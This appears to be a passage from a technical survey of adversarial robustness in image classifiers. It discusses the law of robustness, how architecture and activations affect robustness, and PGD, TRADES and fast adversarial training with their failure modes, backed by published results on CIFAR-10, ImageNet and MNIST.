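A random network has learned nothing about the labels, so its answer is not meaningful even before a perturbation changes the sign of its score. The theorems describe networks before training, and training can move the boundary a long way. In the earlier linear example with coin-toss labels, training increases the boundary's distance from the training inputs from about 0.8 to about 10, but leaves it as close to new inputs as a random classifier's boundary.

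Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment in which they trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They first scaled each image to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This fits the predicted scale, but averaging cluster centres or relying on non-robust features could produce similar distances.

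The theory applies most directly to lazy training, in which a very wide network fits the data while each neuron's weights hardly move. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks of width m in which each neuron's weights stay within a constant times 1/√m of their starting values. They proved that one gradient step on the input x, of length about ‖x‖/√d where d is the input dimension, changes the prediction. The result holds for every network within this limit, so adversarial training cannot help unless it moves the weights further. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from initialisation.

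The proof requires the width m to be at least about d^2.4 and at most about exp(d^0.24), where d is the input dimension. If the constants in these conditions were 1, no width would satisfy both until d reached about three million, roughly a thousand times the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof about networks of ordinary size.

In lazy training, the final network is roughly the initial random function plus a learned correction, so the random function's input gradient can remain after training. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, found that badly scaled initial weights can make lazily trained networks less robust for this reason. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a robustness bound in which the influence of the initial weights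 fades as training continues. Its analysis of training assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, but the losses of deep networks are not strongly convex. Both results suggest that initialisation affects robustness most when the weights change little during training.

### The law of robustness

Architecture also determines how many parameters a network has. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. For n training examples with d features and a network with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant L must satisfy, ignoring constants and logarithms,

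L ≥ √(nd/p).

The inputs here have length about 1. Fitting means bringing the training error below the noise level, the part of the labels that no function of the input can predict.

The argument is easiest to follow for labels of +1 and −1 chosen at random:

1. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussian data among others. Under this assumption, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays from its average. The probability that it differs from its average by 1 or more at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²).
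2. Whatever the average is, at least one of the two labels lies 1 or more away from it. To fit the data, the function must stray that far on about half the examples, so a given function fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters of reasonable size can represent only about exp(p) meaningfully different functions. Unless p is at least nd/L², it is unlikely that any of them fits.

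CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with one parameter per image would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55. With labels of ±1 and inputs of length 1, that constant guarantees a margin of only 1/55, the same scale as the perturbations that fool random networks. To allow a Lipschitz constant of about 1, the network needs about 154 million parameters.

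Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function that nearly achieves this bound. It stores every training input and places a smooth bump of the right sign around each one, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. If the training inputs are at least 1 apart, the Lipschitz constant stays bounded however many inputs there are. But the function gives a score of zero to any input more than 1 away from all the training examples, so it can be smooth on the training set and still be unable to classify new images.

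### How much the law implies for images

Constants and logarithms make 154 million only a rough estimate, and the assumptions about the data affect it even more. Photographs do not fill the whole space of possible pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. If that dimension were 30 for CIFAR-10, nd would be only 1.5 million, and many ordinary networks have more parameters than that. For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and estimated that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would reduce the figure to about 560 million.

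Other assumptions about the data distribution change the law. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption that smooth functions stay close to their average. For arbitrary bounded data, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant loses its factor of √d and becomes about √(n/p). *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) considers data with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger networks, the bound falls to about n√d/p, and Peter constructs data for which this weaker bound cannot be improved in extremely large models.

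For a network with 36 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, the lower bound is about 2.1 under isoperimetry, 0.08 under Peter's assumption and 0.04 for arbitrary bounded data. Only the first is a meaningful restriction, and it is unknown which of these assumptions best describes photographs.

Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could also avoid the need for a large network, because the network would not have to fit the noise. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid that need unless the original is exponentially large.

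### Why size is not enough

Even where the law applies, it gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters to be smooth may still learn a steep function. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) proved this by comparing two simplified models. It measured sensitivity as the length of the input multiplied by the length of the score's gradient with respect to the input, a product that should stay bounded in a robust model.

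A random features model is a two-layer network with a fixed random hidden layer and trained output weights. For a broad class of activations, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many neurons it has. The neural tangent kernel model is a linear approximation of a two-layer network around its initial weights. If its activation is even, meaning that it gives t and −t the same value, its sensitivity falls to about √(nd/p), which matches the law's lower bound.

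In the random features model, the theorem requires an activation whose average slope is not zero, such as tanh. These activations contain a linear component, which even activations such as x² lack. In tests on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, random features models were much less sensitive with x² than with tanh. But the robust kernel model gives an input and its negative the same score, which severely limits what it can learn.

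This positive result need not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, although both concern networks close to their initial weights. Wang and colleagues study ReLU networks that start with a random, sensitive function, whereas Bombari and colleagues use even activations and a model whose initial output is zero.

In practice, larger networks gain more from adversarial training. In MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. Bubeck and Sellke compare these results with their law but call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks and measured accuracy on new images.

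CIFAR-10 shows no comparable jump. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network with 36 million parameters, which reached 50.8% robust accuracy against a strong set of attacks at 8/255. A deeper and wider network with 186 million parameters, above the nominal threshold of 154 million, reached 52.9%, a gain of only about two points.

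Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 58.4%. This made the training set eleven times larger and raised √(nd/p) from 2.1 to 6.9, so the law's lower bound rose along with the measured robustness. This doesn't contradict the law, which applies only if the network fits the noise in its training labels, but it shows that √(nd/p) is a poor predictor of robust accuracy on new images.

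More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to robustness on new inputs. Suppose the noise has variance σ², the clean training error is σ² − a for some a > 0, and an attacker can move each input by ρ. The attack then raises the error on the training set to at most

(√(σ² − a) + Lρ)².

No function can have an expected error below σ² on new inputs, with or without an attack. Robust error on new data must therefore exceed robust training error by at least σ² minus the bound on robust training error. For example, if σ² = 0.25, the clean training error is 0.09 and Lρ is 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.16, which leaves a gap of at least 0.09. Lowering L increases the guaranteed gap, because a smoother fit to noisy labels makes the training set more robust to attack but doesn't make the labels of new inputs more predictable.

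More and colleagues use such gaps to derive lower bounds on L that do not depend directly on the number of parameters. The global bound grows as n^(1/d), while a more local version also depends on the attack radius ρ and the size of the robust loss. Neither is informative on CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is only 1.004 and n^(−1/d), which must be small for the local version to be useful, is 0.996. The proofs also use squared error, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy loss. This work clarifies why smoothness on the training set does not ensure robustness on new inputs, but it does not predict how large an image classifier should be.

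### Width, depth and batch normalisation

The two CIFAR-10 networks of Gowal and colleagues differ in both width and depth, so the comparison does not show which one helped. Without adversarial training, extra width may not improve robustness, as in the two-layer networks of Vardi and colleagues.

Bombari and colleagues point out that one theoretical analysis of width, depth and initialisation averages the network's response over random perturbations. Random perturbations do far less damage than the worst one of the same size, so a change in width could improve average stability without making the network any harder to attack.

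Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and standard deviation over a training batch. If a unit's values have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it makes any perturbation of that unit ten times larger, before a learned scale adjusts the result. This can amplify faint signals that an attacker can exploit. In 2019 Galloway and colleagues reported that batch normalisation reduced accuracy under small adversarial perturbations and noise by double-digit percentages on five datasets. Benz and colleagues later found the same tendency and attributed it to the network's greater reliance on non-robust features.

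Those results concern ordinary training. Walter, Stutz and Schiele found in 2022 that fine-tuning only the batch-normalisation layers on adversarial examples could give a normally trained CIFAR-10 network moderate robustness. The effect of batch normalisation on robustness therefore depends on the training objective. Many successful adversarially trained networks still use it.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

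The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that this jump gives adversarial training poor gradients for finding perturbations and updating the weights. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack and tested it with 200 steps of PGD at 4/255. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function equal to x/(1 + exp(−x)), raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%, without extra computation.

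To find out where the gain came from, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the network but replaced its slope with that of a smooth function, Parametric Softplus, when computing gradients during training.

| Where training uses the smooth function | Clean accuracy | PGD-200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
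| Both kinds of gradient | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All the final networks in this table use ordinary ReLU, so the gains come from better training rather than a smoother function at test time. Using Parametric Softplus in the network itself raised robust accuracy further, to 38.7%. Strengthening the training attack to two steps gained only 0.6 points with ReLU. Doubling the length of training improved clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

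Later experiments showed smaller benefits. Gowal and colleagues also got their best CIFAR-10 results with SiLU, but found that other smooth activations did not necessarily help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, both smooth activations, briefly fine-tuned the network, and then trained it adversarially on ImageNet with a three-step attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.6% with ReLU, 32.6% with GELU and 33.4% with SiLU.

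The gain from SiLU was 1.8 points in one ImageNet experiment and 9.3 in the other. The stronger training attack probably explains only part of the difference, since a second attack step helped Xie and colleagues so little. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also started from a network that had learned with ReLUs, held the batch-normalisation statistics fixed and used a stronger test. It is safer to expect a benefit of one or two points, although smooth activations matter far more when training penalises the input gradient. They do not provide robustness by themselves, since the ordinarily trained Swin models use them and score zero.

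### Convolutional networks and transformers

The 21-point gap between the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and Swin-B is not clear evidence that attention is more robust than convolution, because Swin-B has about 88 million parameters to ResNet-50's 25 million and trained for twice as long. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 with a shortened version of the Swin recipe, but this did not close the gap, even with SiLU.

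Larger convolutional networks come much closer to the transformers. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-L1 with smooth activations and reached 58.6% accuracy under PGD-200 and 82.2% clean accuracy. Swin-L's 59.6% was measured under the stronger AutoAttack, so the one-point difference probably understates Swin-L's advantage.

The closest comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained both the robust Swin models in the first table and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers. RobustBench lists ConvNeXt's base and large versions at 55.8% and 58.5% under AutoAttack, within about a point of the Swin models of similar size. Convolution itself therefore explains very little of ResNet-50's deficit. ResNet-50's smaller size, older design and different training are more likely causes, but these comparisons do not separate their effects.

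## How adversarial training works as a regulariser

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each training input:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the weights and the average runs over the training examples. Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle-point problem, because it minimises over one set of variables and maximises over another.

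If the inner maximum for an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no allowed attack succeeds on that example. However, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so training has to estimate it with an attack, which weakens the guarantee.

### One training step with PGD

For an ℓ∞ budget, one step of adversarial training with PGD goes as follows:

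1. For each image in the batch, draw a random δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ and add α times its sign to δ, where α is the step size.
3. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and every pixel of x + δ to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and update the weights as usual.

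For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. If a pixel starts 5/255 above its original value and the loss gradient at that pixel stays positive, it moves to 7/255 and then 9/255, which the projection cuts back to 8/255.

The weight update treats δ as a constant, although the best δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and δ maximises it exactly. Because δ is already at a maximum, the small shift in δ that follows a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. The loss of a ReLU network is not continuously differentiable, and PGD only approximates the maximiser, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Their adversarially trained wide residual network reached 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3% on clean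 inputs, compared with 95.2% on clean inputs after ordinary training.

Small networks trained on this objective sometimes predicted the same class for every input, even though ordinary training made them accurate classifiers. No perturbation can change a constant prediction, so it can minimise the objective when a network cannot represent a robust boundary, as in the linear two-point example at ε = 4.

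### What the inner maximisation adds to the loss

For a linear model with no bias term, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, so the logistic loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁))).

Take w = (3, 1), x = (1, 1), y = 1 and ε = 0.5. The clean score is 4 and ‖w‖₁ is also 4. The attack moves x to (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the score to 2 and raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.127.

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ outside the logarithm, so its pressure to shrink ‖w‖₁ is always λ. In adversarial training, the pressure from each training example is ε times the probability the model gives the wrong class on the perturbed input. In the example above, this is 0.5 × 0.119, or about 0.06. Multiplying w by five raises the score under attack to 10 and reduces the pressure to about 0.00002. When the attack pushes an input far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, the pressure is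 close to ε, much like that of a fixed penalty with λ = ε.

As the model grows more confident on an example, the gradient from fitting that example and the gradient from the penalty shrink by the same factor, so the balance between them does not change. The weights can therefore grow without limit on separable data when ε is small enough.

### Adversarial training compared with weight decay

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compare the two methods by writing y(w·x + b) as ‖w‖₂·d, where d is the distance from the example to the boundary, negative if the model misclassifies it. Under an ℓ2 attack, the logistic loss becomes

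log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂(d − ε))).

Adversarial training shifts every example towards the boundary by ε. Weight decay limits ‖w‖₂. The larger ‖w‖₂ is, the more the loss depends on examples near the boundary relative to those farther away. With ‖w‖₂ = 5, an example at distance 1 from the boundary has about 150 times as much influence on training as one at distance 2. With ‖w‖₂ = 0.1, the two have almost equal influence, and w points roughly along the difference between the class averages.

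Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the fading penalty is an advantage of adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues reply that it fades only if the model is confidently correct under attack, which requires a small ε. When they trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at ε = 0.25, the penalty stayed near full strength for much of training. The table compares their models with the original undefended model.

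| Training | Clean error | FGSM error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM adversarial training | about 4% | 29% |

The ℓ1 penalty worked better than the ℓ2 penalty, as duality predicts for an ℓ∞ attacker, and adversarial training worked best at about the same clean error. But the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell to chance when Galloway and colleagues set a few pixels, chosen by the size of their weights, to full brightness. The undefended model withstood this attack, and a model with ℓ2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

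They also object to using the same ε for every example. If ε exceeds an example's distance to the other class, training teaches the model to assign the original label to an image that now belongs to the other class.

Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is sounder than adversarial training. Their few-pixel attack shows that adversarial training can leave a model exposed to perturbations outside its training budget. But the case for weight decay is strongest in linear models, where the weight norm and the scores determine the distance to the boundary exactly. Deep image classifiers trained with standard recipes, which include mild weight decay, still have almost no robust accuracy at the usual budgets.

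### The first-order form and where it fails

For a deep network the inner maximum has no exact formula, but the linear approximation to the loss, with input gradient g, gives

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖\*.

To first order, adversarial training adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, measured in the dual of the attacker's norm (ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attacker). Some methods penalise this gradient norm directly, without running an attack.

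The approximation is inaccurate when ε is large or the loss is strongly curved. In the example above, the input gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 0.072, so the first-order form predicts a loss increase of 0.036 at ε = 0.5. The true increase is 0.109, three times as much. At ε = 0.05, the prediction is only about 10% too low. The error comes from the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, which quadruples when ε doubles, while the gradient term doubles.

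The gradient still gives the best direction of attack in this linear model, but that is not guaranteed in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations were less correlated with the input gradient at larger budgets, and some pointed partly against it. Training on PGD examples penalises any rise in the loss that the attack finds, so it penalises curvature as well as the gradient.

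As a result, the first-order form describes adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how far networks depart from linearity around CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear for perturbations up to about the size allowed in training, even in the direction of an attack.

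### TRADES

Adversarial training uses a single loss for accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two. They divide the errors under attack into inputs that the network misclassifies anyway and inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

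L(f(x), y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

D measures how much the predictions on the clean and perturbed inputs differ, and β sets its weight. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) defines D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, for two sets of probabilities p and q, is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean input and 60% after an attack. Standard adversarial training uses only the second probability and has a loss of 0.51. TRADES has a loss of 0.11 for the clean prediction plus 0.23β for the disagreement between the two predictions. If both probabilities were 20%, the disagreement would be zero, even though both predictions are wrong. The disagreement term penalises changes in the prediction whether or not it is correct, so it can be used with unlabelled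 images.

The attack inside TRADES cannot start exactly at x, because the disagreement is smallest there and has zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to x before starting the attack.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* illustrates the trade-off with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose label flips every ε. The most accurate classifier makes no clean errors, but every input is within ε of its boundary, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES favours the accurate classifier when β is small and the constant one when β is large. Similarly, in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), raising β increased robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy.

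| β | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same increase in β raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

With β = 6, a wide residual network reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. These figures predate AutoAttack, so 56.6% is probably too high.

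### Adversarial training as operator-norm regularisation

Roth and colleagues describe the effect of adversarial training through the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input. Its operator norm is the largest change in the scores that an input perturbation of size 1 can cause in the linearised network. The scores and the input can be measured in different norms. If both norms are ℓ2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J. If there is only one score, J has a single row, and the operator norm is the dual norm of that row. For a linear classifier this is ‖w‖\*, which appears in the distance formula.

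Their theorem proves that PGD training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of J at each training input, under three conditions:

- every perturbation within the budget leaves the same ReLU units active, so the network is exactly linear there;
- the attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed scores, measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm;
- the attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step keeps only the newest direction.

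Under the first condition, the scores change by Jδ, and the largest change within the budget is ε times the operator norm of J. The second condition fits TRADES better than it fits standard adversarial training, which uses cross-entropy loss on the true label.

In the ℓ2 case, each attack step multiplies the perturbation by J and then by its transpose. This is the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. If J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2.5, each step multiplies the ratio of the perturbation's first component to its second by (3/2.5)², or 1.44. If the components start equal, the ratio is 1.44 to 1 after one step and about 38 to 1 after ten. Roth and colleagues argue that FGSM training and gradient penalties protect poorly against iterative attacks because one step does not get close enough to the worst direction.

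To test whether adversarial training is equivalent to regularising the network's Jacobian J, CIFAR-10 networks were trained with an explicit penalty on the largest singular value of J at each training image. The penalty was tuned so that their clean accuracy matched that of adversarially trained networks. The two methods gave equal robustness to a ten-step attack. A penalty on the weight matrices of the separate layers, which does not depend on the data, gave almost no robustness.

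Adversarial training also enlarged the regions in which the same ReLU units stay active around real images, but not around random noise. The regularisation therefore acts mainly near the data, and the network can still change sharply elsewhere.

### Free and single-step training

PGD training with K steps needs about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of the extra computation by using the gradients from each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The method trains on each batch m times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. Each new batch starts with the final perturbation from the previous one.

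With m = 8, a CIFAR-10 network reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under a PGD-20 attack with ten restarts, in about the same time as ordinary training. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.3% and 45.5% and took about seven times as long. With m = 2, clean accuracy was 91.5% but robust accuracy was only 33.4%. The experiments in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still use this method.

A perturbation made for one batch has little to do with the images in the next, so Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected in *Fast is better than free* that free training works mainly because the attack starts from a nonzero perturbation. They went back to FGSM training, which uses one attack step per update, and added a random starting point. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. All the networks used the same accelerated training techniques.

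| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

In Wong and colleagues' own comparison, PGD training gave 4.6 points higher robust accuracy than single-step training, though they describe the two as equally effective. Single-step training did match the robust accuracy that earlier work had reported for PGD. Two of the single-step networks had no robustness despite normal clean accuracy.

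### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with FGSM gains some robustness and then suddenly loses it, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training set, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within a single pass, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

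FGSM training evaluates the loss at only one perturbed point per image. Training can therefore cause gradient masking by curving the loss surface so that a full-length gradient step produces a harmless perturbation. This lowers the training loss, but nearby perturbations still fool the network.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment to measure how much the loss bends. This is the average cosine of the angle between the input gradients at x and at a random point within the budget, and it equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients became almost perpendicular. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. A single step was therefore an adequate attack while the loss stayed nearly linear, which suggests that curvature matters more here than the slow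 convergence of the power method.

The collapse can occur even in a shallow network. In a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, a single filter caused it by becoming an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. On clean images this filter's ReLU units were mostly inactive, but slight noise switched on nearly half of them and changed the input gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

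Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that change every pixel by exactly ±ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not explain why a random start helps.

A random start has been shown to shorten the perturbation in FGSM training, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With the recommended step of 10/255, the perturbation after clipping is typically as long as one that changes every pixel by about 7/255. FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise reports no collapse with a step of 4/255.

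Shorter steps only raise the budget at which training collapses. The random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger budgets. Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness, but at 16/255 single-step training reached only 22.2% robust accuracy this way, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

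### Penalising local non-linearity

GradAlign, the remedy from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty to FGSM training:

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)),

where g is the input gradient and η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so it does not favour small gradients. It keeps the loss close to linear, so that a single step remains a good attack, and FGSM training then reduces the network's sensitivity.

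With GradAlign, single-step training on CIFAR-10 came close to ten-step PGD training and did not collapse even at 32/255 or after 200 passes through the data. GradAlign does not stop robust overfitting, a slower decline in robust accuracy on test images. The penalty also roughly triples FGSM training time because it requires differentiating a gradient. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 or 4/255, so the penalty was unnecessary there.

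Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, aligned the class scores instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then removed the alignment term and found that adding noise to the images was enough to prevent the collapse.

### Training without input gradients

All the attacks above differentiate the loss with respect to the input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) replaces the attack with a penalty that does not need this derivative.

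For a given input, the method treats a ReLU network as the same network without its ReLUs, plus a correction. If a layer receives (3, −4), its ReLUs output (3, 0), so they have added (0, 4). The method takes this difference at each hidden layer and passes it through the later layers without their ReLUs, which gives a vector of changes to the class scores. It then multiplies that vector by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the network's scores, and penalises any change from the original prediction. The correction has low rank because each hidden layer contributes only one direction.

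In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the expansion identified seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. Removing these directions from AutoAttack's perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Much of the perturbations' harmful effect therefore comes from the directions that the expansion identifies.

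The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with the ℓ2 budget given as a fraction of the image's length.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Low-rank penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

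Johnson and Rim emphasise that their low-rank penalty matches three-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.02 and 40-step PGD training up to 0.012. This is weak evidence, because the undefended network still classifies at least 98.6% of images correctly at those budgets. The penalty's gains over ordinary training at 0.10 and 0.15 are more informative, but PGD training is clearly better at those budgets. PGD training is also better under ℓ∞ attack. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 70.1% with the low-rank penalty and 88.7% with 40-step PGD training.

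One pass through the training data took 12.7 seconds with the low-rank penalty, compared with 7.8 seconds for one-step PGD and 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST. Like the first-order form, it is weak at large budgets because the expansion describes the network near the clean input, and a larger perturbation switches enough ReLUs on or off to make that description inaccurate.

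## Penalties on gradients and curvature, and limits on the Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training lowers a network's sensitivity by attacking it at every training step. Other explicit methods limit sensitivity through the objective or the architecture. Penalties on the input gradient or input curvature take effect near the training images, and the best of them comes within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet. A limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to every input and can be used to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes a prediction. So far, such proofs cover most test images only for very small perturbations.

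### Bounds from the gradient and the curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how the input gradient and input curvature together limit the distance to the decision boundary. Take two classes and the logistic loss, so that the network classifies x correctly as long as the loss is below log 2. Let c be the gap log 2 − L(x), g the input gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H. If the quadratic approximation to the loss is exact, a perturbation r that reaches the boundary satisfies

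c = g·r + ½ rᵀHr ≤ ‖g‖‖r‖ + ½ν‖r‖²,

with all lengths in ℓ2. Solving for ‖r‖ gives a lower bound on the distance:

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

As ν shrinks to zero, this becomes c/‖g‖, the linear distance formula with the loss in place of the score.

Let u be the unit vector along which the loss curves upwards most. Moving a distance a along u or −u, whichever raises the loss faster, adds |g·u|a + ½νa² to the loss. Replacing ‖g‖ with |g·u| in the same formula therefore gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The table uses c = 1 for simplicity, although the logistic loss limits c to about 0.69.

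| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound, ‖g‖ = 1 | Upper bound, ‖g‖ = 1 and g·u = 0.5 | Lower bound as ‖g‖ shrinks to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

At ν = 12, removing the curvature triples the guaranteed distance, while removing the gradient raises it only from 0.33 to 0.41. This only appears to conflict with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. A linear function is fragile only if its gradient is large, and for a given gradient and gap, upward curvature brings the boundary closer.

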